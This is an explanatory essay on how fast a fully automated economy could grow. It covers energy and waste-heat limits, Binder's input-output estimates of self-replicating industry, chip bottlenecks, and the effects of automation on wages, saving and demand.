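Energy has a firmer limit than any metal. People use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek, so energy use could double only about twelve times before matching that supply. Covering all the land on Earth with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, enough for 8.4 doublings. Leaving half the land for farms, forests and cities would reduce that by only one doubling.

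Waste heat sets a separate limit, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Forethought argues that the Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun. Much lower levels would already cause problems. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Extra heat equal to 1% of that sunlight would therefore warm it by about 0.7°C, and 10% would warm it by about 7°C, before feedbacks such as melting ice added more.

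| Limit | Terawatts | Multiple of today's use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,200 | 67 | 6.1 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 330 | 8.4 |
| Waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight | 12,000 | 670 | 9.4 |
| All sunlight at the surface | 90,000 | 5,000 | 12.3 |
| All sunlight that reaches the planet | 200,000 | 11,000 | 13.4 |

The waste-heat rows apply mainly to nuclear power and fossil fuels. Solar panels use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only insofar as they are darker than the land they cover. Anyone planning for growth beyond six or seven doublings would have a strong reason to prefer solar power, even if nuclear plants were cheaper to build.

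At 2% growth a year, 8.4 doublings would take nearly 300 years. At one doubling every two years, they would take 17 years, and at one doubling a year, less than nine. Halving the energy needed per unit of output would add only one more doubling. So resources probably wouldn't prevent an industrial explosion from starting, but an explosion that kept its initial pace would reach the planet's limits within a decade or two.

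The economy could be very large by then. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, more than 10,000 for every person alive, if each used as much energy as a human body. They would need 10,000 terawatts, more than Binder's panels could collect from all the land on Earth, so some panels would have to float at sea. Forethought expects growth to slow as robots approach the planet's capacity, until they can gather energy and materials from space.

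## How fast today's industry could copy itself

Binder's depletion estimates start from an automated economy that doubles in 10.6 months. That figure comes from a von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The rate depends on how much capital each industry needs and how much of other industries' output it uses.

Suppose robots do all the work and machines are the only capital. One machine makes one unit of steel a year, and building a new machine takes one unit of steel and one year of another machine's time. With 100 machines, growth is fastest when 50 make steel and 50 build machines. Any other split would leave some steel unused or some machines idle. The even split yields 50 new machines a year, or gross growth of 50%. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 40% a year and doubles in 1.7 years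 (with continuous compounding).

If a unit of steel takes two machines instead of one, each new machine takes three machine-years of work, two of them in steelmaking. Two-thirds of the machines then have to make steel, and the economy builds 33 new machines a year for every 100 it has. Net growth falls to 23% and doubling takes 3.0 years, even though machine building is as productive as before.

An actual economy has hundreds of goods, and a similar balance has to hold for each of them:

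output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × amount in use as capital

Here g is the growth rate. In the first example, industry makes equal amounts of steel and machines, m of each, so 2m machines are in use. The balance for machines is m = 0.1 × 2m + g × 2m, which gives g = 0.4. The principle is the same with hundreds of goods, but finding the mix of industries with the highest g requires a computer.

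### Binder's estimate for American industry

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which Binder revised in May 2026, makes this calculation using the American input-output tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. Binder adds data on each industry's equipment and buildings, and on the roads, water systems and public power stations it relies on. This capital totals about $34 trillion. Equipment typically depreciates by 10–20% a year and buildings by 2–4%. The calculation assumes that robots and AI do all the work, that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 techniques, and that all output goes into new capital.

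Growth depends heavily on how much of the time the machines run. The US Census Bureau asks factories how much they produce and how much they could produce, both in normal conditions and in an emergency. Binder uses the answers to define four levels of plant use.

| Use of plant | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| As factories run now | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.90 |
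| Emergency: round the clock, with normal stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 0.50 |

These rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at 0.61 a year is 84% larger after twelve months. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and maintain equipment faster than people, but equipment would still have to cool down and cutting tools would still wear out. The table assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower at emergency use and 0.09 lower with no stops.

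The table also treats labour as free. To include its cost, Binder adds one industry that builds robots and another that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, so it replaces about four people who each work 2,000. Each robot and artificial office worker also needs an AI system running in a data centre. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder calculates that it could replace 130 workers, based on researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would match a human brain. At emergency use, these costs lower the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79.

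If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls to 0.46 per year and doubling takes 1.5 years. Binder writes in his August 2026 article that this would not affect the growth rate significantly, which seems too strong because the rate falls by about 40%. The cost of computing could also be off by more than a factor of ten, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the amount needed spans a factor of 10,000. If an AI worker needed 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, a $425,000 server would replace only one or two people.

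### Waiting for factories

A half-built factory produces nothing. When the economy grows by 2% a year, tying up materials in construction for two years sacrifices little growth. But in an economy that grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same materials could have multiplied almost fivefold elsewhere in that time.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with a one-good economy. Suppose a unit of capital produces A units of new capital a year, each of which starts work only after a delay of τ years. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate solves

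g = A × e^(−gτ)

because the capital that starts work today left the factory τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. If A is 0.8, growth is 0.8 with no delay, 0.59 with a delay of six months and 0.49 with a delay of a year. Doubling A to 1.6 doubles growth if there is no delay, but with a one-year delay it raises growth only from 0.49 to 0.75. The faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more it loses by waiting.

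Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months. The average delay between installing materials and opening the factory is only about half the construction time, since builders install some materials just before the opening. For his main estimate, he assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Six months for structures implies about a year of construction, which is longer than he thinks robots would need.

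The next table adds each cost in turn. The third row doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel, to allow for depletion and the move away from fossil fuels.

| Growth rate (per year) | Plant runs as now | Emergency use | Every hour, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With higher mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
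| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time after all four steps | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

The central result is growth of 0.59 a year, a doubling every 1.2 years, and any consumption would lower it. Before the allowance for mining and fuel, a longer delay for structures, averaging two years, would cut growth at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, but industry would still double in about 17 months.

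Binder checked the American result against 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser tables with 45 industries and assuming free labour. Leaving out Ireland and Britain, where he considers the data unreliable, growth rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The American figure is also 0.54 in these tables, compared with 0.61 in the detailed ones. So the result isn't peculiar to American accounts. The check can't detect errors the method makes in every country, such as missing a part that is scarce everywhere.

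### Starting from today's economy

An economy reaches its von Neumann rate only when it has the right mix of industries, and the American economy is far from that mix.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
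| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

The two-industry economy illustrates the delay this causes. Suppose 70 of its 100 machines make consumer goods, while the other 30 make steel and new machines. Those 30 build 15 machines a year, but 10 of them replace worn-out machines. The economy therefore grows by only 5% a year at first, although its maximum rate is 40%. If consumption stays constant and every additional machine is used to make steel and machines, the number of machines doubles in 5.5 years. The second doubling takes 2.6 years, the third takes 2.1, and later ones approach 1.7.

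Binder also modelled this transition for the United States. A simple version gives a formula for the first doubling. Investors put a fraction f of today's output, Y, into a separate automated sector each year. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, changes by

dK/dt = gK + fY

where g is the von Neumann rate. If the sector starts with nothing, then after t years its capital is

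K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy does. If this takes capital worth κ years of output, K has to reach κY, which happens after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/f)

The table gives the years to the first doubling when κ is 3, roughly the American ratio of capital to output.

| Share of output invested in the automated sector | g = 0.6 | g = 0.3 |
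|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

Cutting investment from 13% of output to 0.1% makes the wait only about three times as long, because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. The growth rate g matters much more. A capital-to-output ratio of 3 is probably too pessimistic for the automated sector. To grow at 0.6 a year and replace 6% of its capital, the sector must produce about two-thirds of its capital's value each year, so its ratio can't be much above 1.5. At that ratio, the first doubling takes about three and a half years if investment is 13% of output.

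Binder's full model covers 71 groups of industries and keeps consumption and net exports at today's level. A planner decides which industries to expand, and the best plan hardly depends on what the planner ultimately wants to produce. Even a planner who wanted to make as many shoes as possible in 20 years' time would do best to build up machinery, metals and construction first and make the shoes at the end.

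Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they already make up a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry uses energy. Without construction lags, the model gives these doubling times for energy output.

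| Doubling of energy output | Plant runs as now | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

If industry operates under emergency use, construction lags average half a year, and half of output goes to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 years. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses are of little use for building factories.

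These times start when machines can do every job. Investors might take a few years to notice or trust the opportunity, and the first robot factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. But companies might already have built many automated factories by then, which would shorten the wait. The model leaves out these effects.

### Estimates from factories and robots

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a simple estimate of the speed without input-output tables. It assumes that an automated factory can produce a copy of itself in two years, in line with the one to three years that companies now need to build power stations and high-tech factories. If three-quarters of the factories make factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

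Forethought compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added value worth about 48% of their physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they had, or 1.4 years if they reinvested continuously. Forethought assumes that running factories day and night would roughly make up for the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could make doubling two to four times faster. It concludes that doubling might take a year or less. The comparison covers only manufacturers, while Binder's tables also include the mines, power stations and construction firms that supply them.

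Forethought's other method starts from the price of a robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which is spread over many years. If that period is ten years and the number of robots doubles in one, each year's robots have to cover about ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building factories within weeks would also be very expensive, if it is possible at all. These costs raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineers and managers might bring it back to about one.

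These estimates all suggest that an automated industry would at first take one to three years to double. Their agreement is encouraging, but they are not fully independent, since Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between factories' output and their capital.

In Forethought's account, physical output would start to rise before robots could replicate, because AI systems would first direct human workers, for instance by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. This estimate looks high unless people also build more machines. In the textbook production function, if capital stays the same, doubling both the number of workers and what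 each can do raises output only 2.5 times rather than four.

Robot factories would come next, and growth would then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Using past cost data from industries such as chemicals, energy and electronics, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, nine doublings would take just over five years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate.

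The last stage would be nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small objects are usually faster to make. A reader of Binder's series who had worked out a design for a self-copying machine shop estimated that shrinking everything to a fifth of its normal size would help cut the doubling time from about a year to five weeks. Forethought uses fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, to estimate that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks. Fruit flies are evidence that complex things can copy themselves quickly. But they make only more fruit flies, from food that something else has produced, so they are much weaker evidence about a system that also has to make chips and power stations.

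Forethought supports these speeds by extending the cost trends from the 100,000 or so humanoid robots that companies had built by 2025 to the 100 trillion that sunlight might support. Those roughly 30 doublings would cut the doubling time to a few hours in the middle case. But the rest of industry has much less room to grow, since energy use could double only about eight times even with solar panels on all the world's land. If mines, factories and power stations improved at the same rate per doubling, eight doublings would cut their doubling time from a year to about eight weeks. Forethought acknowledges that any other kind of capital that improved more slowly would hold back the growth in robots.

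### Chips as a hidden bottleneck

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who shared the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, because Binder assumes full automation from the start. But even the possibility depends on output of every essential product growing at the same pace, and advanced computer chips are the most obvious product whose output might not keep up.

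In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant considers a scenario in which AI does all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots are also available. Even then, the engineer expects output of the most advanced chips to grow by only 17–18% a year over the next two or three years, compared with 14% on current trends. If growth stayed at 18%, chip output would take about four years to double, and so would output of anything that needed chips in fixed proportion.

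Several steps in chip making are slow for physical reasons. An advanced plant costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs lithography machines, which print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each takes four or five months to assemble and a few more to set up. A silicon wafer can then spend months going through thousands of steps. Engineers have to run many wafers to find out why some chips fail, which has typically taken one to two years at plants that make the newest chips. Robots would add little inside an existing plant, since machines already do nearly everything there except maintenance and repair.

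Long delays don't by themselves limit how many plants a company can build at once. If the economy grows at 0.59 a year and a chip plant takes three years to build, companies have to plan for an economy nearly six times as large as today's. That ties up a lot of capital, but it is possible if builders can get enough lithography machines. The stronger objection is that ASML and its specialised suppliers can't expand quickly, but the engineer's evidence for this is weak. The article puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another, and it describes the 20–30% increase in growth rates as ultimately a guess. It also covers only two or three years, and energy output wouldn't yet double in that time even in Binder's own model.

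The number of chips an automated economy needs is just as important. At 130 AI workers per server, replacing all 165 million American workers would take about 1.3 million servers, or ten million AI chips, and chip making could be a small industry. If each AI worker needed 100 times as much computing, it would take a billion chips, and making them might hold back the rest of the economy.

When another reader suggested that chips would be the main bottleneck, Binder replied that they are a small part of the capital that growth requires and that industry could make up for long delays by building more plants. But he said he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the tables might hide the problem within a larger industry. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he gives each industry its own delays, including extra time to get chip plants working and 90 days to process a wafer. If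 permits caused no delays and physical work were as fast as today's best examples, growth would be 0.68 a year, close to the 0.63 from his simpler treatment. This calculation accounts for the delays, but not for how quickly the supply of lithography machines could grow.

### What averages and know-how leave out

A scarce product might not show up in Binder's tables, because they average over everything an industry makes. They show purchases separately for 398 industries, but capital for only about 70 groups, so a chip plant is assigned the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general. Chip making takes a lot of capital. The chipmaker TSMC typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on plant and equipment, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moores Law and Rocks Law* (2025). Figures from 2017 may also be out of date, since the cost of a chip plant doubles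 every four years under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb.

Suppose the steel industry in the earlier example makes two grades in equal amounts. Ordinary steel takes one machine per unit and a special grade takes three, for an average of two. At that average, the economy doubles in 3.0 years. But if new machines need only the special grade, doubling takes 4.6 years, and if they need only ordinary steel, it takes 1.7. Averaging can therefore make growth look too fast or too slow. The OECD comparison suggests that it usually makes growth look too slow, because the American figure fell by 11% in the coarser tables. That is some reassurance about the overall estimate, but even the detailed tables might combine one critical part with products that are easier to make.

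The calculation also assumes that know-how is available. It counts equipment and buildings as capital but not the skills of the people who run them, and it treats a new plant as working as well as the average existing one. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people will limit the growth of AI chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they consider a significant expansion plausible. If AI systems had those skills, companies could copy the systems at little cost and this shortage would disappear. But the systems would first have to acquire the skills, some through experiments that take months. A plant that copies an existing one should need fewer experiments than a plant for a new generation of chips, so growth with unchanged technology may be easier in this respect than the industry's usual expansion.

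### Techniques designed for human workers

Binder's main estimate is probably too low because it assumes that techniques stay the same. Companies chose their 2017 methods when labour was expensive and people had to be present. A mining company has offices, a payroll department and trucks with driver's cabs, none of which a robot workforce needs. Removing these raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 in the version with separate delays for each industry. Binder is more confident in this change than in the others he considers.

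He also assumes that AI brings ordinary plants closer to the productivity of the best ones, and that firms use more robots and less of other equipment, since he puts the cost of robot labour at about 8% of current wages. Cheaper, less durable equipment would also help, as with the short-lived solar panels, because an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. With all these changes, growth reaches 1.28 a year and doubling takes six and a half months. The figures for cheaper equipment are especially uncertain because they rely partly on Claude's judgement, unsupported by measurements, of how far engineers could simplify each kind of capital.

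Industry might copy itself even faster with older techniques. Binder finds that the von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but increased the capital needed for each unit of output. A steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers could therefore suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and much more machinery.

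To estimate the gain, Binder takes 97 goods similar enough to compare across time and has the model use the cheapest technique for each from five years between 1947 and 2017. Growth is 1.12 a year if he includes only the goods he can compare most directly, such as by the ton or the kilowatt-hour, and removes offices and other facilities for people. It rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 if he includes all 97 goods and also assumes better management and less durable equipment, but the comparisons for the added goods are less reliable.

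Binder's overall range for growth using existing and past techniques is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower end has better evidence. He hasn't recalculated the effect of depletion for these techniques, which use a different mix of materials. Faster growth would also make the delays in chip making harder to overcome. At 1.28 a year, a chip plant that took three years to build would open in an economy about 46 times as large as when construction began.

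## Wages, saving and demand when machines do the work

Binder's fastest growth rates require nearly all output to go into new machines, but the people, firms and governments who receive the income from that output decide how much to reinvest. As machines multiply, a shrinking share of that income goes to workers.

In the earlier AK + BL economy, where machines are perfect substitutes for people, the labour share falls from 67% to 0.4% in 77 years as output grows from 1.5 to 257. The wage stays at one throughout, because one worker adds one unit of output a year however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek show that wages in such an economy rise only as fast as people themselves become more productive.

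The labour share includes only pay. A worker with a pension fund or shares also receives part of the income from machines, so workers' living standards depend on who owns the capital as well as on wages.

### Why wages can rise as labour's share falls

If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise a lot. The table compares an economy where machines are perfect substitutes for people with one where the elasticity of substitution is 2. Both economies have one worker and start with the same output and wage.

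| Capital | Wage, perfect substitutes | Labour share | Wage, elasticity of 2 | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 67% | 0.67 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 2% | 2.7 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.02% | 23 | 2% |

With an elasticity of 2, the labour share also falls towards zero, but the wage rises 34-fold because output rises much more. People still do some things differently from machines, and those things become more valuable as machines become plentiful.

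Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing workforce, wages return to their old level once there has been enough investment to equip the larger workforce. If their skills differ, both groups gain from specialising. Existing workers whose jobs the immigrants do best may lose, but total pay for the existing workforce rises.

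A small share of a large economy can still be a lot of money. Engines replaced horses and sails for most uses, but Trammell and Korinek note that real spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They prove that for any amount of capital per worker, there is a labour share at which wages are highest, and that automation raises wages until the share falls to that level. In the one-worker economy from the start, with eight units of capital and a capital exponent of one-third, the worker earns 1.33. If automation raises the exponent to one-half, she earns 1.41, although her share falls from 67% to 50%. At an exponent of three-quarters she earns 1.19, and at 0.9 only 0.65. The argument is therefore less reassuring about machines that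 can do everything than about moderate automation.

### When robots take capital away from workers

Better robots can also cut wages by becoming a more profitable investment than equipment for workers. Trammell and Korinek call such technology labour-depleting. In their example, one sector uses only robots, and the other uses workers and equipment, as in the textbook economy. Investors move capital between the sectors until it earns the same return in both.

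Suppose there are eight units of capital and one worker. A is the output of a unit of capital in the robot sector.

| A | Capital left to equip the worker | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| 1.33 | 0.125 | 11.0 | 0.33 |

In the first row, robots only just match the return on equipment, so all the capital stays with the worker. When robots become four times as productive, seven of the eight units move to the robot sector. Output rises by two-thirds, but the wage halves. Saving more doesn't restore the wage, because any new capital also goes into robots.

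Only technology that makes workers more productive can raise the wage again. With an exponent of one-third on equipment, workers' productivity has to grow more than half as fast as robots' productivity for the wage to rise. If robots improve by 10% a year, wages fall unless workers become at least 5% more productive each year, well above the past rate of about 2% for labour-augmenting technology.

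Machines that can replace workers directly put a ceiling on pay. In Restrepo's model, the wage for a job ends up equal to the cost of the computing power needed to replace the person doing it. That cost varies by job, and he finds that wages would still be higher on average than before AI.

Binder's $30,000 robot gives a rough idea of the ceiling on wages for physical work. It replaces about four people by working nearly all the time. If it loses 20% of its value each year and investors want a 10% return, it costs $9,000 a year, or $2,250 for each person replaced, before power, repairs and computing. If a boom pushed the required return up to 60%, the cost per person replaced would be $6,000 a year. American manual workers currently earn around $40,000 a year, although the smaller sums would buy more than they do now if goods became cheaper too. The ceiling applies only when there are enough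 robots to compete for every job.

Economists can't infer much from today's economy about where wages would settle after full automation. Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise and then collapse, are fitted to economic data, but Trammell and Korinek point out that a slightly different production function would fit the same data and could give a much higher or lower final wage.

### When land is scarce

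Land and other fixed factors make the outlook for wages worse. Adding machines then lowers the value of an hour's work instead of leaving it unchanged, because people and machines share the same land. Trammell and Korinek find that if technology improves everything equally, wages eventually stagnate, even when people and machines aren't perfect substitutes.

If technology improves only the machines, and machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall towards zero. The fall is slow when resources are a small part of the economy. A thousandfold rise in output lowers the wage by about 30% if resources make up 5% of the economy, and by 82% if they make up 20%.

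Wages rise instead if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is less than one divided by the resource share. That threshold is 20 when the resource share is 5%, and 5 when the share is 20%. So, at least while resources remain cheap, land would reverse the gains in the first table only if machines were extremely close substitutes for people.

The fixed factor could also be a rare skill. Automation may then raise pay for people who have the skill and hold down pay for everyone else, and retraining won't help those who can't learn the skill.

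### What would keep wages or labour's share up

Ray and Mookherjee give conditions under which every wage grows without limit even though the labour share goes to zero. In some essential work, a person must still add enough compared with a robot, even when robots do nearly all of that work. The cost of moving into that work must also be limited. If moving is too expensive, only some wages are sure to keep rising.

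One of their production functions suggests what such work might look like. Robots can do a task alone, but a mixed team produces an extra amount that depends on both robots and people. Suppose each robot produces one unit by itself, and the extra is the square root of the product of the number of robots and the number of people. An additional person then adds 5 units when there are 100 robots per person, and 50 units when there are 10,000. People's share of the total falls from about 4.5% to 0.5%, but firms always want to hire them. It is hard to know whether any real job is like this. A human supervisor might be worth more as the number of robots grows, or might just slow them down.

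For labour to keep a positive share of income in the long run, at least one of the conditions behind Ray and Mookherjee's result has to fail. This could happen in several ways:

- Robots may be unable to replicate, so that their price rises with wages.
- Machines may never be able to do some kinds of work.
- People may be able to keep improving at their existing jobs. Ray and Mookherjee assume that training in any one occupation has diminishing returns, whereas an investor can always buy another machine.
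- As people grow richer, they may spend an ever larger part of their income on things that people make. The theorem assumes that spending patterns eventually settle down.
- New technology may favour people over machines. If it favours neither, the labour share still vanishes.

The fourth possibility seems the most relevant if machines can do everything. It requires people to devote a growing share of their spending to human teachers or musicians, for example, as their income rises, and not merely to have a taste for them. The economy described earlier, in which only capital goods are made without labour, is another exception, but a fragile one, since it requires an elasticity of exactly one.

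Farboodi and colleagues find that data-driven automation leads to explosive growth with stagnant wages in the long run. Models of full automation therefore differ much more in their predictions for wages than in their predictions for the labour share.

### How income from machines changes saving

A shift of income from wages to profits could increase investment and speed up growth even if nobody changed their saving habits. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. Economists have built this difference into models since Nicholas Kaldor's work in the 1950s, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses it to examine how automation affects the money available for investment.

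Suppose people save 12% of wages and 48% of profits. When wages are two-thirds of income, national saving is 24% of income, the rate used in the earlier examples. As the labour share goes to zero, saving rises to 48%. In the AK + BL economy with A at 0.5, the higher saving rate raises long-run growth from 6% to 18% a year.

But the owners of capital might save little. Retired people hold a lot of wealth and have less reason to save more. If owners in this example saved only 12% of their profits, their investment would just replace worn-out machines and growth would eventually stop.

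*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) models an economy in which young people work and save, and old people live off their savings. Software lasts, so code written today competes with future programmers. Their wages fall, they save less, and there is less capital for the next generation. Output can end up lower than before the new technology arrived. In the model, carefully targeted redistribution can prevent this. The fall in output depends on wages being the main source of saving, so it is less of a threat if owners and firms reinvest the income from machines.

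Higher returns affect saving too, but economists can't tell in advance in which direction. A return of 40% makes each dollar saved more rewarding. It also makes savers richer, so they can afford to consume more now. The standard rule for a household that plans ahead is

growth of consumption = (net return − impatience) / η

Impatience is the rate at which the household discounts the future, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When the household's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to it if η is 2, and a sixteenth as much if η is 4.

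The table applies this rule to an economy where machines do all the work, with A at 0.5, depreciation of 6% and impatience of 2%. The net return is therefore 44%.

| η | Long-run growth | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 96% |
| 2 | 21% | 54% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 33% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 20% |

Growth varies tenfold although the machines are identical. Trammell and Korinek show that if the machines also keep improving, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating as long as η, which measures people's unwillingness to wait for additional consumption, stays the same. Growth would stop accelerating only if η rose quickly enough as people got richer.

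Higher saving isn't guaranteed in less extreme cases either. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes an optimistic simulation in which households save more and the capital stock grows. That simulation assumes that productivity rises more, and that much less existing capital becomes obsolete, than in the comparison case. The extra capital also lowers the return on investment, which limits further accumulation. Self-replicating machines could avoid this limit because their return needn't fall as they multiply.

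### Growth of 11.7% or 2.2%

In *Saving for the Machines*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde (2026) simulates automation with and without a change in saving, keeping the technology the same. Growth reaches 11.7% a year if households choose how much to save to suit their own interests, but only 2.2% if saving stays at 23%, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025. These figures come from EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), which reports the main results from an excerpt of his research.

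Saving rises mainly because capital receives a larger share of income. We can estimate the increase needed with the simple growth formula from earlier, sA − d. With depreciation of 6%, growth of 2.2% at a saving rate of 23% implies an A of about 0.36. Growth of 11.7% would then require saving and investing about half of output. Fernández-Villaverde's model is more complicated, so this is only a rough estimate.

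The gap between the two results is more informative than the 11.7%. Automation raises the model's ten-year interest rate after inflation from 5.1% to 13.6%. US government bonds yielded only 2.77% in October 2026, so even the model's starting point is some way from current conditions. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

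Fast growth could also leave some people much worse off. In Fernández-Villaverde's simulation, households that own no capital and spend all they earn suffer a loss equivalent to between two-fifths and two-thirds of their consumption. He estimates that keeping their consumption on its previous trend would temporarily cost up to a fifth of GDP. If GDP grew by 11.7% a year and the trend was 2%, the cost would fall from a fifth to a tenth of GDP in under eight years. It would be highest at the start, when the economy would also need investment most.

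### How much consumption slows an industrial explosion

Binder calculates that if an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services going to people. Since investing half as much makes doubling take about twice as long, his figure implies that the economy would double in ten months with full reinvestment, close to his estimates before accounting for construction lags. With half reinvestment, his central estimate of 1.2 years would rise to a little over two years.

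People now consume about four-fifths of output, so immediately cutting that share to half would reduce consumption by more than a third. With output doubling every 20 months, consumption would return to its old level after 14 months and be far above it a few years later.

In his model of the transition from today's economy, Binder avoids even this temporary sacrifice by not letting consumption fall. The table shows how long energy output takes to double if industry runs around the clock and construction lags average half a year. The saving rates are upper limits, because the economy invests less at first if necessary to maintain consumption.

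| Share of output saved | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

Raising the saving rate above about 70% hardly speeds up growth, because the industries that make machinery and building materials can't expand any faster. Even with a saving rate of 20%, energy output doubles in less than six years if there are no construction lags. Binder doesn't try to predict the saving rate, but he thinks a military race could push it very high, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could lower it.

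Saving matters more in the long run than these first doublings suggest, because its effect compounds. It also matters more if Binder's estimate of what machines can produce is too high. An economy with an A of 0.75 needs to invest only 8% of output to cover depreciation of 6%, but one with an A of 0.2 needs to invest 30%.

### Who would buy the output?

In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff worries that by taking people's jobs, software is limiting their ability to buy what it can supply.

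In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, the economist Basil Halperin gives the standard reply that income equals output, so the money has to go to someone. When a robot factory sells a lorry, the proceeds go to its owners, suppliers and lenders, and to the government in taxes. After 77 years in the AK + BL economy, the worker could buy less than half a per cent of output, and owners could buy the rest. Owners could also spend their income on machines, and a mining company's order for robots adds to demand just as a family's order for a car does.

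There is enough purchasing power, but the people who hold it may not want to spend it. Imas models this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, where income moves from workers, who spend nearly everything they earn, to owners who already have most of what they want. Spending then falls, machines stand idle and output shrinks.

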